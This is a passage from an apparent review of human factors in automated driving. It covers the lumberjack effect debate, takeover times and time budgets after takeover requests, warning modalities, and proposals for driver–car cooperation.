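Russell and colleagues (2016) tested this at Stanford University in a real car whose steering they could alter. Several times, participants drove a short course that included a lane change, then let the car drive itself back to the start. While the car was driving itself, the researchers changed either how far the front wheels turned for a given turn of the steering wheel or the speed at which the participant would next drive. After such a change, participants steered differently from before and needed some time to adjust, even though they knew about the change in advance.

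The change in steering was deliberately artificial. Few cars become much more sensitive to the wheel during automated driving, although higher speed or a wet road can also change how a car responds. The experiment also doesn't show how often such errors would lead to a crash, since a clumsy lane change that is harmless on an empty course might not be beside a lorry. The experiment is useful mainly because it isolates the motor side of unfamiliarity. Participants steered worse even though they had no traffic to understand and no surprise to cope with.

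### The lumberjack claim

If automation causes these problems, more of it might make them worse. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance while it works but does more harm when it fails.

Wickens defines "more" automation as a higher degree of automation, which depends on what the automation does and how much choice it leaves the person. In an aircraft, a collision-avoidance aid might display all nearby traffic, pick out the most threatening aircraft, suggest a climb or a turn, or tell the pilot to climb. In a car, the equivalents would range from a mirror light that signals a vehicle alongside to a system that changes lanes by itself.

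The robotic-arm experiment compared three degrees of automation. Some participants steered the arm unaided, some steered it along an orange guide line on the screen, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. While the line was correct, participants were faster and more accurate with it than without it, and they did best with the autopilot. On the seventh trial, the line led into a table and the warning of nearby obstacles failed. Participants who relied on the autopilot then did worst, while those who steered along the line themselves did only slightly worse than those without any aid.

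The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others, which covered 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the meta-analysis and defends it against critics. The experiments had used very different tasks and scales, so the meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and compared this ranking with the results using a rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

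| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The pattern matches the claim, but the last two correlations are modest. The correlation with performance after a failure was far stronger (−0.90) in experiments comparing automation that only informs people with automation that also selects an action. That would be worrying for cars, since automation at Levels 2 and 3 does much more than inform the driver. However, only two of these experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the figure is uncertain.

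Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the effect extends to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students. In those four, most of the correlations were zero. They accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions for simple tasks, but think it should have included a warning to designers against applying those predictions to complex systems.

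Zero correlations are weaker evidence against an effect than they seem, because the meta-analysis treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. A small experiment could therefore produce a zero even if there was a real effect, and one of the four experiments had six participants.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the claim with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures under four conditions, each with a different degree of computer assistance. While they worked, a pressure-relief valve failed to close. More automation did not make crews worse at dealing with the valve or reduce their workload. It improved their situation awareness, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

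Wickens and colleagues raised several objections:

- The valve had failed, while the computer that helped with the procedures was still working. One would expect better help to improve the response to such a fault.
- The test of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, and someone could answer that from general knowledge of the plant without knowing whether a valve was open or closed.
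- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 and agreed with all of these except the first. She thinks a broken valve is a fair example of what happens in real plants, where automation often fails because something connected to it fails. She added that each crew met a stuck valve in four scenarios, so the valve can hardly have surprised them after the first. The crews also had a checklist, whereas out-of-the-loop problems are worse in continuous control and when other tasks compete for attention.

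Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered the complaint about too little data by adding data from two more scenarios. This made a real difference much easier to detect, but they still found none in response time or task performance. They also replied to Endsley that the later scenarios had not become easy, since some crews still failed to find the solution, and that the work did involve several problems at once. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued more generally that researchers have defined automation failure too loosely to know which failures are suitable for testing such predictions.

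The critics have shown that the lumberjack effect is not a general law, because if it were, the larger set of nuclear data should have shown at least some sign of it. But their experiment doesn't refute the narrower claim that people do worse when automation that was doing their task suddenly stops or goes wrong, because the automation they tested never failed. Even Wickens and colleagues call the evidence from complex settings ambiguous.

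Driving seems more like the laboratory tasks than like running a nuclear control room. It requires continuous control, often alongside a competing task, and the driver has no crew, no written procedure and usually no training in how the automation fails. The effect should therefore appear in cars, though it may not be large. *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2012) found that drivers responded well to incidents under high automation, so poor responses are not inevitable.

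The role of situation awareness is also less settled than the lumberjack account implies. Wickens acknowledges that the correlation is weak and doesn't prove that lost awareness causes the poor response. The best evidence for a causal link is another experiment from the NASA talk, in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. When the aid first gave bad advice, their performance dropped sharply, but an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes made the drop much smaller and also improved their awareness. This suggests that better information can reduce the drop in performance, although the experiment did not compare failures at different degrees of automation.

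Automation can make driving safer overall even if drivers become worse at handling the situations it leaves to them. Suppose a driver meets ten dangerous situations while driving manually and mishandles one. If automation resolves nine of the ten, the driver has to handle only one, but might mishandle it half the time. The driver is then five times as likely to mishandle each situation, but the expected number of accidents falls from 1 to 0.5. If the automation resolved only seven, three would remain, and the expected number would rise to 1.5. The lumberjack effect therefore matters most when automation is good enough for drivers to rely on but they still have to take over fairly often.

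### From seconds to years

These effects last for very different lengths of time. Some begin to fade as soon as the driver looks up and steers. The driver can find the nearest vehicles with a few glances, and the steering usually feels right again after some corrections, since each one shows the driver how the car responds.

Expectations about the car don't fade in this way, because nothing in ordinary driving corrects them. They can build over weeks of trouble-free use and may then collapse after one failure. Experience also seems to make automated driving feel less demanding. In a 2019 study discussed by Vasta and Biondi, only drivers used to partial automation found it less demanding than manual driving. In most experiments, newcomers use the system for an hour or less, so the results may underestimate how much owners come to rely on it.

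Loss of skill takes the longest to develop and is the hardest to study. The experiments described by Kaber and Endsley and by Wickens lasted hours at most, too short to measure it. The most useful evidence comes from pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control and their scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

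Pilots who reported that their minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that the skill depends partly on whether people keep following the flight when they have nothing to do. But Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not show how good each pilot had been before. Pilots who are weak at navigation may also be more inclined to daydream.

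If drivers are like these pilots, people who hardly drive by hand any more will probably still be able to keep a car in its lane, but they may have more difficulty judging whether a gap is large enough or noticing early that traffic ahead is about to slow. There is little direct evidence for this in drivers, and getting it would require following the same people for years. The comparison also applies only to people who learned to drive before they had automation. Kessel and Wickens found that people monitoring a system benefited from earlier practice at controlling it themselves, and someone who learns to drive mainly by supervising a car may never get that practice.

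## What a takeover request can restore, and how fast

Drivers who receive a takeover request have a few seconds to make up for what they missed while the car was driving. They must notice the alert, look at the road, understand the traffic, decide what to do, return their hands and feet to the controls, act, and then steady the car. A good alert helps with the first two steps almost at once. It is less clear how much it helps with the later steps, partly because many experiments stop timing at the driver's first input.

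### From the alert to a steady car

Suppose a driver is reading e-mail in an automated car at 100 kilometres per hour when a chime sounds because a crashed car is blocking the lane ahead. The driver looks up and sees the obstacle, but has to check the mirror and look over the shoulder to find out whether the next lane is free. The driver cannot choose sensibly between braking and changing lanes until these checks are done, and by then the driver's hands have probably been on the wheel for a while.

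Gold and Bengler timed some of these steps in 2014. With a time budget of 5 seconds, drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds on average and touched the steering wheel after 1.5 seconds. With a budget of 7 seconds, these times were 0.9 and 1.8 seconds.

Getting the hands and feet ready seems to be largely a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites two experiments in which the time this took hardly varied with the traffic situation. Deciding what to do depends more on the traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, also covered in the review, younger drivers with no other task made their first deliberate input after 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

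Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its travel. A driver can pass either threshold without looking in a mirror, and some drivers brake because they don't yet know what else to do. After the first input, drivers still have to find out where the other vehicles are and get used to how the car now responds to the wheel.

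### What a late start costs

At 100 kilometres per hour a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so a time budget of 7 seconds corresponds to about 194 metres. Until the driver brakes, the car uses up this distance at full speed. Stopping from a given speed within a given distance requires a constant deceleration of speed² ÷ (2 × distance). Since the distance left is the speed multiplied by the time left, this simplifies to

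deceleration needed = speed ÷ (2 × (time budget − time before braking))

| Driver starts to brake after | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 139 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 3 s | 111 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 5 s | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 s | 28 m | 13.9 m/s² |

A driver who starts after 3 seconds has to brake firmly. One who starts after 5 seconds has half as much time left, so needs twice the deceleration, which is close to an emergency stop and may be impossible on a wet road. After 6 seconds it is too late to stop, because ordinary tyres can't provide enough grip even on dry asphalt.

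The calculation assumes that the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes and that the brakes then work at full strength immediately. Some cars slow down while they wait for the driver, which leaves more time. If the next lane is free, the driver could also steer around the obstacle, which takes less distance than stopping at this speed.

### Five seconds or seven

In a 2013 experiment reported in *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 kilometres per hour while they did a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and at the same moment the car alerted them to take over. Half had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7.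 A separate group faced the same crash while driving manually, with no alert.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The acceleration figures combine braking and sideways forces, so a high value means an abrupt manoeuvre. Drivers given 7 seconds spent part of the extra time deciding and the rest on the manoeuvre. Three of the 15 drivers given 5 seconds either came to an unnecessary complete stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was kept empty, so nobody hit a vehicle there, but on a real motorway some drivers might have.

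One comparison suggests that the problem was more than a shortage of time. The automated group with 7 seconds had more time left after their first input than the manual drivers with 5 seconds, yet their manoeuvres were about twice as abrupt. Gold and colleagues concluded that two extra seconds could not fully make up for having been out of the loop. The manual drivers had been following the traffic and steering all along, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a poor understanding of the traffic from those of a poor feel for the steering. The analysis also included only five manual drivers in the 5-second condition, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance.

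### Why takeover times vary so much

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment to find out what affects takeover time.

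| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic* | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A request the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover rather than the first | 1.00 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

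Holding a phone or tablet delays a driver's takeover much more than reading from a fixed screen does, presumably because the driver must first put the device down.

Drivers don't always take over as fast as they can, and they tend to take longer when the time budget is larger. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with 7 seconds instead of 3 therefore took over about 1.9 seconds later, but still had about 2.1 seconds more for the manoeuvre. The longest average in the meta-analysis came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than those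 under pressure. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one, and researchers who treat the fastest response as the best may favour alerts that startle people into acting.

The slowest drivers are most at risk, and the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds doesn't show whether they can respond within a 7-second budget. Takeover times have a long tail, and they vary more between drivers in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82). In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) describe collisions as outliers in the distribution and note that the meta-analysis covered the speed of takeovers but not their quality.

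The meta-analysis also could not cover how long the car had been driving itself or how drowsy the drivers were, because many studies did not report these factors. Both matter a great deal for unfamiliarity. Only five of the studies used a real car. Manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, give a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. But these records probably come mostly from test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they don't show how quickly someone would respond after half an hour of reading.

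### How much time to allow

Designers need to allow time for the manoeuvre as well as the driver's first input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* therefore divides the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer. Across studies that recommended a budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, a total of about 8.7 seconds. In one experiment that tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

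The average buffer is less reliable than it looks, because in eight of the eleven studies the review lists, the recommended buffer was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better without showing that it is enough.

A takeover request can also come too early. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and extra time adds little to safety once they have enough. People differ on how early is too early. In a study of older drivers, participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. Some researchers would therefore adapt the time budget to each driver's state, but the car must then judge that state correctly.

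### Knowing the situation and being able to cope with it

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, investigated which drivers take over quickly and well. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, they used the same combination of memory tasks and traffic densities as the 7-second experiment described earlier. The car drove at 100 kilometres per hour, so the braking table above applies directly. After exclusions, they had data from 466 takeovers by 57 drivers.

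Researchers compared situation awareness with what they call spare capacity, which is a driver's ability to do the task minus the task's demands. An experienced driver on an empty road has more spare capacity than a nervous driver in dense traffic, who may have none. The researchers measured both from drivers' ratings after each takeover and from their eye movements. They first trained a statistical model to predict each outcome from age, gender, experience and driving style, then measured how much adding awareness or spare capacity reduced the typical error.

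| Outcome | Error reduction from awareness | Error reduction from spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Driver's rating of the crash risk | 13% | 26% |

Awareness helped predict the quick, almost reflexive steps. Spare capacity better predicted when drivers began to control the car deliberately and, generally, how well they did it. Once the model included spare capacity, awareness did not significantly improve its predictions of takeover time. An alert may therefore get drivers to look up and press the button without making the next few seconds any easier.

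Drivers who took longer to take over also checked their side mirrors more. Some may have been slow because they were struggling, but others may have looked before acting, as the drivers in the BMW simulator should have done.

These results don't show that spare capacity causes good takeovers. Drivers rated their capacity after the event, and someone who has just had a bad takeover will probably rate it lower. Drivers' ratings of their own awareness are unreliable too. As in the earlier 7-second experiment, the automated stretches were very short, so the drivers had little to catch up on, which might partly explain why spare capacity mattered more than awareness.

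### Sounds, pictures and vibrations

In the few direct comparisons that Zhang and colleagues found, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with a sound or a vibration than with a purely visual alert. This is plausible, because a driver who is reading can easily miss an icon on the dashboard.

Combining alerts can save a little more time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* summarises an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which adding sound to a visual alert shortened takeover time by 0.45 seconds, whether drivers were talking on the phone or watching a video. Adding vibration as well brought a negligible further gain.

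A virtual-reality experiment at the University of Osnabrück seems to contradict this, because visual warnings made people faster and spoken ones did not. It used LoopAR, an open-access toolkit that Nezami, Wächter and colleagues (2020) built to study takeovers without an expensive simulator and described in *WestDrive X LoopAR*. Participants wear an eye-tracking headset and drive with a gaming wheel and pedals. The route runs about 11 kilometres over a mountain road, through a village, along a country road and onto a motorway, in a landscape modelled on the area around Baulmes, Switzerland. Each hazard zone has invisible boundaries. If the car touches one, the screen goes black and the car reappears beyond the hazard.

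Huang, Derakhshan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, recruited 255 people at two job fairs and analysed the driving of 157. Each participant met the same 12 critical events in about 10 minutes, such as animals or pedestrians on the road, other vehicles and landslides. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four conditions:

- **No warning** (43 people in the analysis).
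- **Spoken warning** (28): a woman's voice said "warning".
- **Visual warning** (36): a red triangle with the word "warning" appeared on the windscreen, and red boxes marked the hazards.
- **Both** (50).

Participants who saw the visual warning, with or without speech, reacted faster than those who got only the spoken warning or none. Speech alone did not make people significantly faster than no warning. All three kinds of warning (visual, spoken and combined) led people to look at the hazard for longer, with no significant differences among them. The warnings also made participants less anxious and more trusting, but their anxiety and trust ratings had no significant relation to how fast they reacted or how long they looked at the hazards.

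In the researchers' statistical model, drivers who saw the hazard had about 3.7 times the odds of avoiding a collision (a coefficient of 1.31), where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If drivers who did not see the hazard avoided a collision half the time, those who saw it would do so about 79 per cent of the time. Each kind of warning roughly doubled the odds, even after accounting for whether the driver saw the hazard. In a second model, drivers also did better if they reacted sooner and if they looked at the hazard for longer.

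The visual and spoken warnings are hard to compare because they gave different information. The red boxes showed where the danger was, while the voice only said that there was danger. A voice that said "pedestrian on the right" might have done much better. As far as the published description shows, the participants also had no non-driving task, so their eyes were probably on the road when the triangle appeared. The results are therefore compatible with the meta-analysis. Sound is better for getting the attention of somebody who is looking elsewhere, and a picture can help somebody who is already watching the road find the hazard.

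Several other features of the experiment make it weak evidence about unfamiliar drivers:

- **Frequent events.** With a critical event about every 50 seconds, participants must soon have expected the next one. The meta-analysis found that people are already a second faster at their second takeover, and these drivers had twelve.
- **Exclusions.** The researchers left out 98 people (38 per cent), mostly because the eye tracker was inaccurate or they had not completed the whole route. If people with some kinds of warning were more likely to drop out, the groups may no longer have been comparable.
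- **Low explanatory power.** The main model had a pseudo-R² of 0.086, on a scale where 0 means that it predicts no better than the overall success rate. Most of what decided whether somebody crashed was something else, perhaps the difficulty of the particular event.
- **An unsuitable test.** Huang and colleagues compared reaction and gaze times with tests designed for the same people in every condition, although each person was in only one. The published values fit a comparison of 28 pairs, the size of the smallest group, which suggests that the analysis paired unrelated people and ignored the rest. Arbitrary pairing would not create false differences by itself, but it wastes data, so the test could have missed a real benefit of speech.

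The link between seeing a hazard and avoiding it may also arise partly because a crash cuts the event short and leaves less time to look at the hazard. Some hazards may have been easier both to see and to avoid. The figure of 3.7 therefore probably doesn't measure how much making a driver look would help.

Warnings helped even after the model controlled for whether participants had seen the hazard. Without a warning, some participants may have noticed a pedestrian but assumed that the car would stop. A warning makes it clear that the driver has to act, which a glance at the road does not.

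Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, added the smell of peppermint to a takeover tone. Eighteen participants watched the road during 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving and then had to avoid a stationary vehicle. In one condition, participants heard only the tone. In the others, an experimenter received the cue to spray peppermint either when the tone sounded or three seconds earlier.

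Average takeover times were 3.8 seconds with the tone alone, 3.2 with simultaneous spraying and 2.1 with early spraying. However, technical problems left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, and not all of these yielded a takeover time. Each condition also had its own driving scenario, which might explain the differences. Only two of the eight participants in the early condition reported smelling anything, so the peppermint probably did not cause the faster responses in that condition. Wang and colleagues treat the results as ideas for further experiments rather than evidence that scent helps.

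The collisions are more informative than the comparison between alerts. Participants crashed in 16 of the 33 trials, although they had been watching the road and had no other task. The researchers call the scenario a demanding stress test, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary traffic, but it does show that drivers can hear an alert, respond within a few seconds and still crash. Participants also rated simultaneous tone and scent as the most effective alert, although it had the highest share of collisions (7 of 13), so their ratings may be a poor guide to safety.

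### What an alert leaves to the driver

Looking away is the cause of unfamiliarity that an alert can correct most easily. A sound or vibration gets most drivers to look up within about a second, and marking the hazard on the windscreen can shorten their search for it. An alert can also correct the belief that the car will deal with an obstacle, which might have helped the drivers on the test track who watched a stationary car and waited for the automation to brake. But the car must first detect that it has reached its limit, so it gives no alert for obstacles it fails to detect.

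Understanding the traffic takes longer. A red box around a crashed car doesn't show the driver whether somebody is overtaking. The driver still has to check the mirrors and judge the gaps, and the BMW experiment suggests that many drivers act before doing so. A longer time budget helps if drivers use it to look around. The car can provide it only by detecting the problem early enough, and at 100 kilometres per hour, each additional second means detecting it another 28 metres ahead.

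An alert cannot restore a driver's feel for the steering. Participants in the Stanford experiment still needed time to adjust, even though they had advance notice. A driver who has had no part in the steering before the request can only begin to adjust after taking over, in the few seconds when a mistake matters most.

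## The argument for cooperation instead of interaction

After a takeover request, drivers have to regain their picture of the traffic and their feel for the steering with little help beyond the alert. Some researchers think the car should keep helping after the request, or should never hand over all control at once. They describe this as a move from interaction to cooperation, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech.

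### How cooperation differs from interaction

Two things interact when the actions of one change the actions of the other. A driver interacts with the car by pressing a button, or by looking up when it chimes. Much early research on computers dealt with machines such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. A self-driving car and its driver both act on the same traffic, which keeps changing even if neither does anything.

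Jean-Michel Hoc, a French researcher who studied automation in air traffic control and later in cars, developed an account of cooperation for such changing situations. *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* gives a closely related definition drawn from psychology. Two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to detect and deal with that interference. Hoc adds that the purpose is to make each agent's own task, or a shared task, easier.

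"Interference" is a neutral word here. *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, which applies Hoc's framework to cars, distinguishes mutual control from mutual conflict. If a driver is about to pull out and the car warns of a vehicle alongside, the car has interfered usefully. If the driver wants to slow down while the car accelerates, they are in conflict. The driver and the car can cooperate with different goals as long as each takes account of the other's.

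The same paper suggests that many of the psychological problems with car automation come from poor communication between driver and machine. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the Stanford steering experiment knew the car would respond differently and still steered badly at first.

Hoc also distinguished cooperation in action, cooperation in planning and meta-cooperation. On the motorway, driver and car cooperate in action when they adjust to each other's steering, and in planning when they decide together whether to overtake a lorry before the roadworks. Meta-cooperation concerns the information each has about the other. A driver might know that the car brakes late for stationary vehicles, and the car might have a record of how large a gap the driver likes to keep.

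Researchers disagree about what counts as cooperation. Walch and colleagues exclude shared control of the steering, and contrast their narrower usage with that of Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who regard shared control as cooperation at the level of steering and braking. The broader usage fits Hoc's definition better, since two agents can deal with a conflict through a steering wheel as well as through a question on a screen.

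### Cruise control, lane keeping, overtaking and a horse

Suppose a driver using conventional cruise control wants to take a downhill bend more slowly. Driver and system interfere with each other until the driver brakes, which switches the system off. This arguably resolves the interference, but the system responds the same way whether the driver is slowing for the bend, making room for a merging car or touching the pedal by accident. It seems reasonable to call a machine's response cooperation only if it depends on some estimate of what the person is trying to do, since otherwise any device with a cancel button would qualify.

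A lane-keeping system can interfere much more. Suppose a driver moves towards the edge of the lane to give a cyclist more room, and the system steers back towards the centre. In this unpleasant form of interaction, the two work against each other, and only the driver responds to the conflict, by pushing harder.

*Human-Machine Cooperation in Car Driving for Lateral Safety* (Hoc, Mars and colleagues, 2006) describes a milder conflict on a test track. A device kept the car in the centre of the lane while the driver controlled the speed, and it took bends differently from the drivers. Drivers also had difficulty returning to manual steering in situations the device could not handle. Hoc and colleagues suspected complacency, but thought drivers would have needed more time with the device to trust it and work with it properly.

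In a second experiment, the device only checked the driver. When the car strayed more than 60 centimetres from the centre of the lane, the device either played a sound on that side or moved the steering wheel to prompt a correction. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane of 3.5 metres has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so the prompt would come 25 centimetres before the car reached the line. Hoc and colleagues noted no adverse effects on cooperation. This supports mutual control, although drivers also had less to lose track of because the device did far less of the driving than in the first experiment.

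A car that asks permission to overtake comes closer to the definition. It might detect a slow lorry and a free lane, and propose to pull out. The driver, who has seen signs for roadworks, refuses. Each has contributed information that the other lacked, and they have settled the disagreement before the manoeuvre starts. If the driver approves every proposal without looking, however, only the car is assessing the situation, and the driver isn't cooperating even though the system is designed for it.

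Flemisch proposed the horse and rider as a model for automated vehicles. A horse watches its footing and will usually avoid a tree even when the rider isn't paying attention. The rider chooses the way, can hold the reins loosely on an easy path and tightly on a hard one, and feels through the reins and saddle when the horse hesitates. H-Mode, a design named after the metaphor, lets driver and automation influence the vehicle at the same time. Walch and colleagues write that the driver's share of influence can vary and that both sides receive feedback, for instance through forces on the controls.

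Horse and rider satisfy Hoc's definition more fully than the other examples, but the comparison makes the car seem a better partner than it is. Unlike a car, a horse has its own reason to avoid running into a tree, because it would get hurt. Horse and rider also get to know each other over months, while somebody who picks up a rental car may be on a motorway within ten minutes. Riders generally stay in contact with the reins, so the metaphor suits a driver whose hands are on the wheel better than a Level 3 driver who is busy with an e-mail.

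### What joint activity requires

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, use "joint activity" for any task to which more than one human or machine contributes. Driving with cruise control is therefore a joint activity, though it is hardly cooperation. They want to know how to design machines for such activities, and they start from five things a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, look at the situation from another point of view, and coordinate.

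They turned these into fourteen design rules after reviewing 120 articles. Under two of the rules, technology should be no more assertive than necessary and should defer to people. A lane-keeping system that followed these two rules would push gently and yield to a driver who wants to pass a cyclist. Eight practitioners tried an early version of the rules on five designs, and another thirteen each used a revised version to rate two technologies. Their comments helped make the rules usable, but such ratings can't establish that people perform better with machines that follow the rules.

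A driver and a car may also need things from each other that no division of tasks describes. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, make this point in criticizing the well-known ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined in 1978 for remotely controlled underwater robots. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

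A car that asks permission to overtake is at level 5. But one such car might display only the word "Overtake?", while another might show the gap, the vehicle approaching from behind and how certain the automation is. These are very different cars to drive, and both are at level 5. Johnson and colleagues therefore put interdependence at the centre of design, and they reworked one of the middle levels to show what each side relies on the other for. Applied to overtaking, their analysis looks roughly like this:

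| Step | What the driver needs from the car | What the car needs from the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a manoeuvre | The options, their ranking and the reasons for it | Preferences, such as avoiding late lane changes |
| Approving it | A definite proposal, the reasoning and the degree of confidence | Approval and any limits, such as a maximum speed |
| Following it | Progress, and any change in the traffic | What to report, when and how |

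Some of these dependencies are hard, meaning that nothing can happen without them. For example, the car can't overtake until the driver approves. Others are soft, meaning that they help but aren't necessary. Johnson and colleagues give examples from human teams, such as "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain". The remark about rain would have helped the driver in the earlier example, who read e-mail while the road got wet. Johnson and colleagues observed that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

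Gary Klein and colleagues had listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in 2004. Directability, transparency and predictability are among them, and Johnson and colleagues argue that designers can't meet such challenges by making the machine more independent. For driver and car, researchers have since proposed four requirements:

- Mutual predictability, so that the driver can tell what the car will do next and the car can estimate what the driver will do.
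- Directability, so that the driver can change what the car is doing without having to switch it off.
- A shared representation of the situation, so that both work from compatible pictures of the road and of each other's plans.
- Calibrated trust, so that the driver relies on the car for what it can do and not for what it can't.

The test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to brake had a good view of the road but could not predict the automation. Conventional cruise control is predictable but has no picture of the situation to share with its driver. Trust depends on the other three requirements, since drivers can hardly adjust their reliance on a car whose next move they can't foresee. Airline pilots in an interview study covered by Walch and colleagues thought well-judged distrust and a clear display of the system's status were important, and they advised future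 drivers to ask themselves regularly "what if?"

Cooperation requires the driver and the car to share a picture of the situation, but a driver who has been reading has almost none to share, which is the problem cooperation is meant to solve. Cooperation can help only if the car supplies what is missing, or if the driver has taken enough part in the driving beforehand to keep some of that picture.

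### The Osnabrück proposal

In *From Interaction to Cooperation*, König, Keller and colleagues (2020) at the University of Osnabrück apply the idea to out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity and ask how a distracted driver can regain control quickly. They argue that a car should not only give the driver information but also interpret what the driver intends to do and support the movement, which would make driver and car "true cooperation partners in joint action". The preprint's abstract covers this in a few sentences and reports no results, and each step of the argument needs its own defence.

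#### Unfamiliarity is partly a matter of movement

König and colleagues base their approach on embodied cognition, a family of theories in which thinking depends on the body and what it is doing. Proponents think that perceiving and acting are much more closely connected than in the traditional view, where the brain takes in information, works out what to do and then signals the muscles. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball keeps rising at a steady rate in the field of view. The fielder doesn't have to calculate where the ball will land, but the method works only while the fielder is running.

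Steering depends on a similar cycle of looking and moving. If taking part in this cycle is part of knowing the road, a driver who stops steering loses some of that knowledge, however carefully they watch. The Osnabrück group still held a view like this in 2024, when Huang and colleagues counted missing motor processes as part of the out-of-the-loop problem.

One can accept the evidence and still reject the theory. Perhaps the brain simply stores a model of how the car responds, and the model goes out of date when the car speeds up or the road gets wet. This traditional explanation also predicts clumsy steering after a takeover. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues found that people's eyes move in much the same way whether or not they are steering, which counts against any strong claim that watching without acting is a different kind of seeing.

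König and colleagues' proposal requires only the weaker claims that drivers lose some motor readiness and that telling them about the situation doesn't fully restore it. The Stanford experiment supports both, but it doesn't show how much of the danger after a takeover comes from impaired movement. Some of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the test track never put their hands on the wheel, and help with a steering movement is useless to a driver who hasn't started one.

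#### Visual aids restore only information

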